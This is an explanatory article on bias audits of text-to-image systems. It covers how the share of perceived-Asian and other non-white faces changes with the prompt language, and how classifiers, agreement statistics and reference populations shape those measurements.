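# People of color and Asian people in AI-generated images, and how their share changes with the language of the prompt

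## How a written request becomes a picture of a person

Text-to-image systems such as Midjourney, Google's Imagen and the image tool in ChatGPT turn a written request, the prompt, into a picture. When the prompt asks for a person, the picture shows someone with a particular face, skin and hair, even if the prompt mentioned none of these. Researchers audit these systems by entering many prompts and sorting the people in the pictures into groups, such as white, Black or Asian. The shares of these groups are often uneven, and they can change when the user writes the same request in another language.

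Take a portrait of an accountant. In English the prompt reads "A photo of the face of an accountant", in German "Ein Foto vom Gesicht eines Buchhalters". Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, ran this pair and similar prompts for 150 other occupations on five image models, with four images per prompt. FairFace, a widely used classifier that assigns a gender, an age group and a race category to a face, then sorted the results. For one of the five, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the shares were:

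| Perceived ethnicity | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| White | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| Asian | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| Indian | 8.1% | 0.5% |

These figures pool all 151 occupations, not just accountants, and the German set includes some gendered wordings that English lacks. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also had the largest shift of the five models; in one of the others, the white share fell slightly in German. Still, neither prompt specifies an ethnicity, and non-white faces almost disappear in German.

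### From the prompt to the picture

Several pieces of software process the prompt before the user sees an image. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues prefer the word "system" to "model" because many components contribute to the final image and it is hard to tell which is responsible for a given feature. Here, "text-to-image system" means the whole product, and "image model" the part that generates the image.

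In many commercial products the first step is prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites, expands or translates what the user typed. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to "generate a banana", the system first turned those words into a short paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) notes that users typically can't turn this step off or even see it. But OpenAI's *Image generation* guide shows software developers where to find the revised text, and Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* shows them how to turn the rewriter off.

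The text, revised or not, then goes to the text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each one into a long list of numbers called an embedding. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes the encoder as a pretrained language model, sometimes used with additional encoders. Qwen-Image-2.0, a recent example, uses Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). When the encoder is a large language model, it may also process standing instructions from the developer along with the user's words.

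The image model receives only these numbers, not the words. So in a system without prompt revision, "accountant" and "Buchhalter" can lead to different faces only because the encoder turns them into different numbers.

The image model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The version that Abdulrahman and colleagues describe, flow matching, is simple enough to write down. During training, developers take a real picture $x_0$ and mix it with noise $\epsilon$:

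$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

At $\sigma = 0$ the mixture is the clean picture, and at $\sigma = 1$ it is pure noise. The network sees the mixture, the noise level $\sigma$ and the encoded text $c$, and learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the system begins with pure noise and repeatedly moves a little way in the opposite direction:

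$$x_{\sigma'} = x_\sigma + (\sigma' - \sigma)\,v(x_\sigma, \sigma, c)$$

Here $v$ is the network's prediction and $\sigma'$ is the next, lower noise level. The network uses the encoded text at every step, so the text can influence the face from start to finish. The steps operate on a compressed form of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

In some products, these parts are less separate. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the same model handles text and generates images. Products can also filter both requests and finished images. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes classifiers that block some requests before generation begins, and a check on the finished image before the user sees it.

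### Why one prompt gives many people

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the path from prompt to image in two formulas. In the first, $e = f(u; s)$, the user's prompt $u$, interpreted according to the developer's instructions $s$, becomes the text embedding $e$. In the second, $x = g(e, \epsilon)$, the image model turns the embedding and random noise $\epsilon$ into the image $x$.

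The same prompt for an accountant usually produces a different person each time because each image starts from a new draw of the noise $\epsilon$. A prompt therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over people, and researchers estimate the share of Asian faces in that distribution by generating many images. Prompt revision can add a second source of randomness. In an example from Google Cloud's documentation, one request for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes produces two different rewrites of the prompt, each with its own image.

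Users can fix the noise by setting a number called the seed. If two pictures made with the same seed differ, something other than the noise caused the difference. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), whose benchmark supplied most of the occupation prompts used by Klassert and colleagues, give an example involving gender. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, they gave a model called MultiFusion the same seed and the same sentence, once with the English "doctor" and once with the German "Doktor". The two pictures are nearly identical except for the person's perceived gender. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that changing the language can alter the person while the noise stays the same.

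An individual user will have trouble noticing any of this. Suppose each image has a 16 percent chance of showing a face that FairFace labels Asian, as in the pooled English results above, and the draws are independent. A user who asks for four images has a $0.84^4$ chance, about one in two, of seeing no such face. At the German share of 2.4 percent, the chance is about 91 percent. So two users who each get four white faces may well be drawing from very different distributions, and it takes hundreds of images to tell those distributions apart with any confidence.

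### What the prompt leaves open

An unspecified prompt asks for an image of people but names no ethnicity, nationality or place. "A botanist" is unspecified, while "An Asian botanist" is not (both examples come from Park and colleagues). A prompt can specify one trait and leave the others open. For example, "A male computer programmer" specifies gender but not ethnicity.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length omits much of what a picture has to show. A sentence about a woman eating breakfast beside her pet makes sense without specifying the food or the animal, but a picture has to show a particular breakfast and a particular animal. Hutchinson and colleagues expect image models to choose such details using correlations in their training data. Fraser, Kiritchenko and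 Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, similarly write that the model must "fill in the blanks" with what it has learned.

A picture of a person does not always have to show an ethnicity. Hutchinson and colleagues discuss two ways of handling a detail that the text leaves open. One is to keep the image equally vague, for instance by drawing a stick figure or a person who faces away from the viewer. The other is to return a varied set of images that covers the possible readings. A request for "a photo of the face" of someone mostly rules out the first option, because viewers will interpret the skin colour and features of a realistic face in good light. Fraser and colleagues asked three systems for portraits and found that between 1 and 6 percent of the images gave at least one annotator no cue to skin colour. The remaining option is to vary the images, and a count of groups can measure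 that variety.

The sentence about the accountant names no country, so by the definition above it is unspecified in both languages. The prompt language complicates this a little, because one could argue that a request in German already hints at a place, and that a user in Germany expects people who look like the people around them. But German is also the language of Germans whose families came from Vietnam or Ghana. "A living room in Italy", which Urman and colleagues submitted in Italian, is a different kind of request because the user has named the place. Results from the two kinds of prompt measure different things and shouldn't be averaged together.

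### Perceived ethnicity and the two groups

The accountant in the picture isn't a real person, so they have no ancestry to look up and can't be asked about their ethnicity. Luccioni and colleagues write that such figures have "no inherent gender or ethnicity", although they have features that viewers interpret as social markers. Perceived ethnicity is the group that an annotator or classifier assigns a depicted person to, based on appearance.

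The racial or ethnic label given to a generated face is a judgment about a picture. There is no real person who could say the label is wrong, so one can only show that other viewers would have chosen a different one. Fraser and colleagues stress that they annotate generated images and not real people, and they record skin colour from lighter to darker instead of using ethnic categories. That choice is defensible, but it can't yield a share of Asian faces, because skin colour alone doesn't separate Asian people from other groups.

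The two most important groups here are "perceived-Asian" people, meaning depicted people whom an audit categorizes as "Asian", and "non-Asian people of color", meaning those perceived as neither white nor Asian. In most audits, "Asian" means East and Southeast Asian and excludes South Asian. Who counts as a non-Asian person of color depends on the audit's categories. Klassert and colleagues report four: white, Black, Asian and Indian. Their shares add up to 100 percent, so a face that a viewer might call Latino or Middle Eastern was either given one of these four labels or left out of the count.

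For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the perceived-Asian share is 16.0 percent with English prompts and 2.4 percent with German prompts. The share of non-Asian people of color (Black plus Indian) is about 16.3 percent in English and 1.0 percent in German. The second group includes people perceived as Indian, even though India is in Asia, because the classifier treats Indian and Asian as separate categories.

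Whether the Asian share differs between languages can depend on which faces are counted as Asian. For DALL-E 3, in the same study, the perceived-Asian share drops from 17.3 percent in English to 14.9 percent in German. If faces labelled Indian are included, the shares are 40.8 and 40.3 percent, almost the same. The same regrouping changes little for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where the combined share still falls from about 24 to about 3 percent.

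### How often, how, and whether at all

People who complain that an image system "can't do" Asian faces, or does them badly, may mean that such faces rarely appear when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Or they may mean that the faces always appear in the same clothes or the same role, or that they asked for an Asian person and got someone else.

All three can be described using the distribution introduced earlier. Frequency is the probability that a picture gets the label "Asian" when the prompt doesn't name a group. Portrayal concerns everything else in the picture, such as dress, setting, occupation and expression, given that the person has that label. The ability to draw a group on request is the probability of the label when the prompt names the group, as in "An Asian botanist".

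A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A system could show Asian people in a third of its pictures and put every one of them in traditional dress. Counting people would miss this kind of problem, which Urman and colleagues call flattening when a culture is reduced to a narrow representation, and stereotyping when that representation also consists of recognizable clichés.

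A model may also be able to depict a group that it rarely shows by default. The clearest evidence again concerns gender. When Friedrich and colleagues used explicitly feminine job titles, the models produced almost only female-appearing faces across languages. The same models produced stereotyped images when the prompt left gender open, so a low share of women in those images was evidently not due to an inability to depict them in the job. The same might be true of ethnicity, but testing that would require prompts that name the group in each language.

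The comparison of English and German accountants concerns how often Asian people appear. When German prompts name an occupation but no ethnicity, the perceived-Asian share in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images is 2.4 percent. This figure doesn't measure how the few Asian people in those images look, or what would happen if the user asked for "einen asiatischen Buchhalter" (an Asian accountant).

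## How perceived ethnicity is counted, and against what

Researchers have to choose the prompts, decide which images to discard, fix a list of categories and assign each face one label before they can report that 16 percent of a system's faces are Asian. To say that this share is too low, they also need a reference distribution, the population shares they compare the images with. Each of these choices can change the result by several percentage points, and sometimes by much more.

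### Making the images

Audits use a prompt template and change only one word or phrase at a time. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight image models for "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", then for the same portrait with an emotion word added. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) named an occupation, a place or a surname and added a long instruction asking for a neutral, front-facing ID photo. Such instructions make faces easier to classify, but they also limit how widely the results apply, since a user who types only "a nurse" may get a different mix of people.

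The number of images sets the sampling error. If a group's true share is $p$ and the audit draws $n$ independent images, the measured share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the usual 95 percent margin is about twice that. For a true share of 16 percent, 24 images give a margin of roughly 15 points either way, which is nearly useless. (Fraser and colleagues drew 24 images per system for their plain "portrait of a person" prompt.) The 1,000 images that Wei and colleagues drew for each model and prompt give a margin of about 2 points. Klassert and colleagues drew only four images per prompt, but pooling all prompts gave them up to 1,812 English and 2,416 German images per model. That is enough for the overall shares in the two languages. It is far too few to say anything about accountants in particular.

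A face detector then removes images in which it finds no usable face. Wei and colleagues replaced every rejected image until they had 1,000 faces again. They rejected at most 1.8 percent of any model's images with the plain prompt, but 29 percent of the images from Wan2.1, a Chinese model, with "fearful" in the prompt, because several models often draw frightened people with their hands over their faces. Friedrich and colleagues record the number of attempts, which rises when a model often fails to produce a visible face. Rejections distort the ethnic shares only if the rejected images have a different ethnic mix from the rest, which is hard to check without a face to label.

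Some teams use human raters to label perceived ethnicity, and others use FairFace. Mucher and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, to label each picture with exactly one of five words: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

### What FairFace can and cannot tell apart

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, built their classifier from 108,501 photographs, most of them from Flickr. They began with the categories of the US Census, split some of them, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. Three online workers labelled each face, and a label stood if at least two of them agreed. If all three differed, three new workers labelled the face, and the researchers discarded the photo if those three also differed. The classifier was therefore trained to predict how most raters would classify a face, which may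 differ from how the person would describe themselves. Its training data also contained few of the most ambiguous faces, because the procedure removed them.

Kärkkäinen and Joo then tested the classifier on photographs from other sources: tweets, news media and pictures of protests. Its average accuracy varied widely by group.

| FairFace category | Accuracy on outside photographs |
|---|---|
| White | 92.8% |
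| Black | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% |
| Indian | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% |
| Latino | 24.7% |

Merging East and Southeast Asian into one "Asian" category raises the accuracy for that group to 88.3 percent, because a Southeast Asian face that FairFace labels East Asian then counts as correct. This makes the perceived-Asian share more reliable. An audit that reported Southeast Asian people separately would have very weak support for its figures.

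The Latino figure is the worst of the seven, and *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that FairFace frequently labels Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian. Klassert and colleagues counted 23.5 percent of DALL-E 3's English-prompt faces as Indian, but many viewers might call some of those faces Latino or Middle Eastern.

Wei and colleagues checked FairFace on generated faces most thoroughly. On 739 real portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a standard research collection, the classifier got the race category right 87 percent of the time with five categories and 90 percent with four, after they merged Indian and Latino. On 40,000 generated images whose prompts named a group, it was right 79 percent of the time with five categories and 88 percent with four. DeepFace, another classifier, reached 80 percent on the generated images with four categories.

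The test on generated images has a weakness because it treats the ethnicity requested in the prompt as the correct answer. If an image model draws a white woman when asked for a Latino woman, the test counts the image model's mistake as FairFace's. Wei and colleagues noticed a similar problem in two of the models, where the faces generated for "Indian" looked much like the Latino ones.

To see whether people would do better, Wei and colleagues showed 19 volunteers 300 generated faces, 50 from each of six groups. The volunteers' labels matched the prompt for 97 percent of Black, 96 percent of Asian and 89 percent of white faces, but they often confused the other three groups. They labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and Latino faces Latino and Middle Eastern about equally often. The volunteers were acquaintances of acquaintances, not a representative sample,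 but the contrast is large. The researchers also measured how far apart the groups lie in FairFace's internal representation of faces. White, Black and Asian faces formed well-separated clusters, while Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces overlapped almost completely. Because the representation is FairFace's own, the overlap is better as an explanation of the classifier's errors than as evidence that the faces really look alike.

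They responded by merging Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". This makes the remaining numbers more trustworthy but, as they acknowledge, loses considerable detail. If a model stopped generating Indian people and generated more Latino people instead, the count would not change.

When the prompts combined a group with an emotion, FairFace labelled as white no more than 2 percent of the faces requested as Asian and only 70 to 80 percent of those requested as white. If an audit finds too many white people, misclassified Asian faces are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

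Small shares need more caution, even with a good classifier. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 88 percent of Asian faces and wrongly labels 1 percent of all other faces as Asian. It would measure a true share of 16 percent as 14.9 percent, but a true share of 1 percent as 1.9 percent, nearly double. When the true share is that small, there are so many non-Asian faces that the ones wrongly labeled Asian slightly outnumber the Asian faces labeled correctly.

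### How far two observers agree

To gauge how reliable the labels are, audits report how often independent observers give the same one. Raw agreement is misleading, because two raters who both write "white" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly describe values above about 0.6 as substantial agreement.

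Kappa can be very low when nearly all images show the same group. In *Beyond the stereotypes*, Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues (2024) had three reviewers label 1,200 generated pictures of anesthesiologists. The reviewers labelled 96 percent of DALL-E 2's heads of department white, and kappa for that set was only 0.13. If two raters each call 96 percent of the images white and the rest non-white, they will agree on 92 percent by chance, so even 93 percent agreement gives a kappa of about that size. But kappa was 0.87 for Midjourney's obstetric anesthesiologists, even though 92 percent of them were labelled white.

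In the audit by Mucher and colleagues, two team members labelled 300 of the same images and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79. Each agreed with Gemini somewhat less, at 0.72 on average. Agreement on the Hispanic category was much weaker, at 0.46 on a version of kappa for several raters. Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic that the humans saw as white, so an audit that relies on it will find fewer white people than a human panel would. *EquiSteer* (2026) reports a similar result for race overall, with two human annotators disagreeing with each other about as often as either disagreed with the best available classifier. A better classifier wouldn't help much in that case, because there is no single human answer for it to match.

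Published agreement between classifiers ranges from excellent to poor, and differences in setup explain much of the gap. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.94 for three classifiers. But its prompts named an ethnic group, and its categories left out Latino and Middle Eastern people. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) kept six groups and used prompts that named none. FairFace and DeepFace agreed on 56 percent of those images, with a kappa of 0.41, and human annotators had to help settle the rest. Audits of prompts that name no group face the same conditions as this second study, unless they merge the groups that are difficult to classify.

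### Why skin tone is not a substitute

Measuring skin colour might avoid these problems. Dermatologists use the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The scale distinguishes light shades more finely than dark ones. The newer Monk scale has ten shades. Software can also measure colour directly, without fixed steps. Mucher and colleagues used a neural network to find the skin pixels in each image, averaged them, and converted the result to CIELAB, a colour system with one axis for lightness (0 to 100), one from green to red and one from blue to yellow.

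In practice, skin colour has not proved easier to label than race. Fraser and colleagues sorted skin only into darker, lighter and in-between, but their labellers' agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.54 to 0.64. It was lowered partly by lighting that varied from image to image. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), an automatic labeller was right 99.9 percent of the time on gender but only 63.4 percent on three broad bands of skin tone.

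The shades of different groups also overlap. Kärkkäinen and Joo plotted the skin colour of the faces in their dataset and found that it did not help distinguish East Asian faces from white ones. A skin-tone audit would therefore not detect a system that replaced every East Asian face with a white one of the same shade. People with the same label can differ widely in tone. Among faces that Gemini labelled Black in the audit by Mucher and colleagues, the average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 50.1 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast. A count of categories would miss this difference, so skin tone is best treated as an additional measurement of how a group appears.

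### Turning shares into a distance

Once every face has a label, the audit has a set of shares $P_1, P_2, \dots, P_N$, one for each of $N$ categories, and a reference with shares $Q_1, Q_2, \dots, Q_N$. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |P_i - Q_i|$$

Total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. A TVD of 0.25 means that a quarter of the images would have to show someone from a different group for the shares to match. The formula includes a factor of one half because every surplus in one group is a shortfall in another, so each difference would otherwise be counted twice.

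Even a system that drew people at random from the reference would have a TVD slightly above zero by chance, so a small TVD from a small sample is weak evidence that a system differs from the reference. For five groups in the proportions of the US physician workforce (shown below), a rough calculation gives an expected TVD from chance alone of about 0.06 for 100 images and 0.02 for 1,000.

Kullback-Leibler divergence weighs each group by the ratio of the two shares. In the direction that Wei and colleagues use, it is

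$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

This measure rises sharply when a group in the reference is almost absent from the images. If the group is completely absent, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Wei and colleagues nevertheless report 5.07 for one model that generated no Black faces in 1,000 images, so they presumably replaced the zero with a tiny number, and the result depends on which number they used. They also report TVD, which needs no such replacement.

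Mean absolute deviation (MAD), which *DALL-Eval* (2022) applied to gender and skin tone, usually compares the shares with an equal split:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

The maximum MAD, when everyone belongs to one group, is $\frac{2}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$, where $N$ is the number of categories. That is 0.375 for four categories, 0.278 for six and 0.18 for ten, so MADs from audits with different category lists are not comparable. The order of averaging also affects the result. Friedrich and colleagues compute the deviation for each prompt and then average over prompts. If a system drew only Asian nurses and only white pilots, pooling the two jobs first would give an even split between the two groups, while computing each prompt separately would give the maximum deviation for both.

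### A worked example with 1,000 physicians

*Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* (Lee, Morcos and colleagues, 2024) reports full counts, so its audit is convenient to recompute. In February and March 2024, the researchers generated 200 images on each of five platforms, including DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. These systems are now old, so the numbers illustrate the method, not what current products do. The prompts asked for the face or photo of a doctor or physician "in the United States". Because they name a place, they are not unspecified prompts. Two raters labelled the images with a kappa of 0.81, and disagreements were settled by consensus. The audit compares the results with a 2023 Association of American Medical Colleges survey covering 886,030 physicians.

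| Group | Generated images | US physicians | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.0% | 63.1% | +18.9 |
| Asian | 4.4% | 21.0% | −16.6 |
| Black | 11.5% | 5.8% | +5.7 |
| Latino | 1.1% | 7.1% | −6.0 |
| Other | 1.0% | 3.1% | −2.1 |

"Asian" here includes South Asian people. The distance is

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.189 + 0.166 + 0.057 + 0.060 + 0.021) \approx 0.247$$

so about 247 of the 1,000 pictures would have to show someone from another group. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is about 0.29. The missing Asian physicians contribute most to it.

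When everyone who isn't white is merged into one group, the images are 18.0 percent nonwhite and the profession is 36.9 percent nonwhite, which gives a TVD of 0.189. This is 0.057 lower than with the groups kept separate, exactly the surplus of Black physicians, because that surplus now cancels part of the Asian and Latino shortfall. The systems drew twice the expected share of Black physicians and about a fifth of the expected share of Asian ones, but the nonwhite total shows only that they drew half the expected share of people of color.

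A merged count of nonwhite people can hide differences between groups. Jasper Art's physicians were 46 percent nonwhite, well above the real 36.9 percent, so the merged count shows people of color as overrepresented. But 28.5 percent of its 200 physicians were Black, only 14.5 percent were Asian, and none were Latino. Even the five-group table hides differences between platforms. Jasper Art produced half of all the Black physicians in the audit, while the Black share on the other four platforms together was 7.3 percent, not far above the reference.

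Researchers sometimes merge ethnic groups because they have too few images in each. Gisselbaek and colleagues did so for that reason, and found that 64.2 percent of DALL-E 2's anesthesiologists were white, close to the 61.1 percent among members of the American Society of Anesthesiologists. This doesn't show whether the remaining third included roughly the right number of Asian people. Counting perceived-Asian people and non-Asian people of color separately avoids the worst of this problem, although the second group can still hide opposite errors. Adding together the Black and Latino rows above, for example, would hide the errors in each.

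The Latino row may be unreliable, because workforce surveys typically record how people identify, while raters record how a picture looks, and many Latino people look white to a rater. If all the missing Latino physicians were among the pictures labelled white, the TVD would fall from 0.247 to about 0.187, but the Asian shortfall would not change.

### Choosing the reference

The same 1,000 pictures score very differently against other references. Against equal shares for the five groups, the TVD is 0.62. Against the world population it is about 0.71, because white people are the only overrepresented group and Wei and colleagues put their share of humanity at around 11 percent. Which comparison is fair depends on values, but each reference also has technical limits.

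No organization publishes the world's population by race, so Wei and colleagues built their reference from United Nations figures by assigning whole regions to one category: Europe to white, sub-Saharan Africa to Black, East and Southeast Asia to Asian, and India and Latin America to Others. For the United States and Canada, they used national statistics on race. The reference is adequate for detecting large gaps, but it counts every Brazilian under Others, including those whom a rater would call white or Black.

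National statistics are more precise where they exist. Mucher and colleagues used the US Census to look up the racial makeup of single occupations, cities and surnames. With national statistics, the result depends on the country chosen. Of their three models, the one furthest from US census data had a mix they describe as closer to the world's, with many more Asian faces. An occupation's workforce is a narrower baseline still, and using it can change the result for one group but not another. Asian people make up a much smaller share of the US population than of US physicians, so their shortfall in the pictures of physicians would look far smaller against the general population.

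Such figures are unavailable for many countries. Gisselbaek and colleagues asked the European Society of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care for its members' ethnicity, but the society doesn't collect this information. Klassert and colleagues compared the gender of their generated workers with German employment statistics, but for ethnicity they measured only the deviation from equal shares.

The main advantage of using equal shares as the baseline is that they require no data. However, they depend entirely on the category list. With the four categories that Klassert and colleagues used, the expected Asian share is 25 percent. With FairFace's original seven, East and Southeast Asian people together would get 29 percent and white people 14 percent. The actual US physician workforce also deviates from an equal split, with a MAD of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the generated physicians.

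A comparison between prompt languages doesn't need an outside reference, because the shares in one language serve as the reference for the other. In images of accountants and other workers, the TVD between the English and German shares is 0.29 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 0.05 for DALL-E 3. Classifier errors also distort this comparison less, provided they are equally common in both languages. With the error rates assumed earlier, a real drop of 10 points in the Asian share would be measured as a drop of 8.7 points.

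## Who appears when an English prompt names no ethnicity

When an English prompt doesn't mention ethnicity, most people in the resulting images look white. The share varies with the system and the request. In audits from 2026, four versions of Stable Diffusion produced about 60 percent white people when asked for workers, while two commercial systems from Google and OpenAI produced about 96 percent when asked simply for a person. The perceived-Asian share in the same audits ranged from zero to 18 percent. A few audits found mostly Asian or mostly nonwhite people instead, and these exceptions have several causes.

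### A person and nothing more

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested whom two image generators depict when asked only for a person. The prompts were "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestrio ran each prompt 400 times on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (also known as Nano Banana) and 400 times on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using the versions available in late January 2026. The classifier DeepFace then labelled all 3,200 faces.

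| Perceived ethnicity | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Latino | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |

Non-Asian people of color make up 4.1 percent of the people in Gemini's images and 2.8 percent of those in GPT Image 1.5's. DeepFace labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people Asian. When a group never appears in $n$ independent images, its true share is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, or below 0.2 percent here. GPT Image 1.5 drew six Asian people in 1,600 images. At that rate, a user who asked for 100 pictures of a person would have roughly a 31 percent chance of seeing at least one who looks Asian. Both systems have a TVD of about 0.85 from the world population.

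The four wordings gave similar ethnic shares but different shares of men and women. Men made up 99 percent of the people GPT Image 1.5 generated for "a human being", but 27.5 percent for "someone". So this system's default ethnicity seems much less sensitive to small changes in wording than its default gender.

The near-absence of Asian people is probably real, because classifiers and human raters rarely confuse Asian faces with white ones. The Latino and Middle Eastern shares are less certain. Balestrio also measured skin colour and found it noticeably darker in Gemini's pictures than in GPT Image 1.5's, by more than 1.6 steps on the ten-step Monk scale for the prompt "a person". Some faces DeepFace labelled white may therefore look Latino or Middle Eastern to a person. But Balestrio points out that 94 percent of Gemini's people were women, often with blush and warm-toned makeup, and that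 such makeup makes the software measure skin as darker and redder.

A larger audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026), covers 27 systems, including newer ones such as GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8. Some of its prompts left out ethnicity, but it studied how attractive the faces looked and reports no ethnic shares for those prompts.

### Prompts that name a job

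A prompt that names an occupation usually produces a more varied group of people. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with five wordings for each, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". Each version made 20 images from each prompt, for 2,000 images per version and 8,000 in total. DeepFace again labelled the images. The table's last column covers everyone it labelled neither white nor Asian.

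| Version | White | Asian | Non-Asian people of color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 56.7% | 18.0% | 25.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 57.1% | 16.1% | 26.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 60.7% | 13.3% | 26.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 62.0% | 15.2% | 22.8% |

Across all four versions, 59.1 percent of the people were white. About a quarter were non-Asian people of color: 9.7 percent Black, 8.9 percent Middle Eastern, 6.0 percent Latino and 0.7 percent Indian.

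Gupta and Brown, who were mainly interested in gender, checked DeepFace's gender labels by hand on 50 images but did not check its ethnic labels. They also used a setting that makes DeepFace return a label even when it finds no face. However, their result for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is close to that of a second audit, which used a different classifier. Gupta and Brown found 15.2 percent Asian faces using DeepFace and 20 occupations, and Klassert and colleagues found 16.0 percent using FairFace and 151 occupations. An estimate of about 15 percent for this model therefore seems fairly reliable.

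The two audits differ on who the other nonwhite people are. FairFace labelled 8.1 percent of the faces Indian, over ten times the share that DeepFace found across the four versions. Some of this gap comes from the category lists, since Klassert and colleagues report no Latino or Middle Eastern category. Neither audit gives a believable figure for people who look Indian. Comparing the broad groups is safest, but even then the white shares differ by almost 6 points, at 67.7 and 62.0 percent.

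That difference also weakens the evidence that newer versions draw more white people. The white share in Gupta and Brown's audit rose by 5.3 percentage points from version 1.5 to version 3 Medium, more than sampling error would easily produce with 2,000 images per version. But a different list of jobs and a different classifier changed the result for a single version by about as much. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* found no steady trend either. In its results, the mean absolute deviation from equal ethnic shares, averaged over ten occupations, rose from 0.162 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.185 in 2.1, then fell to 0.166 in XL. On this evidence, the newer versions were not clearly more varied than the older ones.

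Other systems drew a roughly similar or higher share of white people when prompted in English. In an audit by Klassert and colleagues, 69.7 percent of the people Midjourney v6.1 drew were white and 11.9 percent were Asian. Wei and colleagues asked eight models for a portrait of a person, and three of them drew white people more than 80 percent of the time.

The share of white people varied widely between jobs in Gupta and Brown's audit. Social workers were 46.8 percent white and judges 68.8 percent, with 400 images of each. High-status jobs were not always whiter. Engineers were only 50.5 percent white, partly because more of them looked Asian, while receptionists were 66.8 percent white. Jobs historically dominated by men were 56.3 percent white on average, compared with 62.0 percent for jobs historically dominated by women. Gupta and Brown attribute most of this gap to Asian faces in technical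 jobs.

That last result may be unreliable. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* tested three of the same Stable Diffusion versions with the prompt "a photo of the face of" a software developer. White people made up 100 percent of the faces from version 1.5, 91.9 percent from 2.1 and 84.6 percent from XL. These figures come from only about 50 images per version, and the prompt used "software developer" where Gupta and Brown used "programmer". Still, sampling error doesn't explain why one audit found only white developers in version 1.5 while the other found unusually many Asian people in technical jobs. The labels in *Image-Perfect Imperfections* deserve more trust, because it used two classifiers and had human annotators settle disagreements. Even so, the share for one job in one audit is weak evidence.

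The earliest audits of image models already found a white majority. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) showed that early models exaggerated ethnic and gender disparities when asked for occupations or personal traits. Luccioni and colleagues (2023) found mostly white men in the pictures that Stable Diffusion and other systems made for about 150 occupations. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" with its pictures of people from named groups and found that the pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned men from Western countries. These studies established the problem, but they tested models that few people would choose today.

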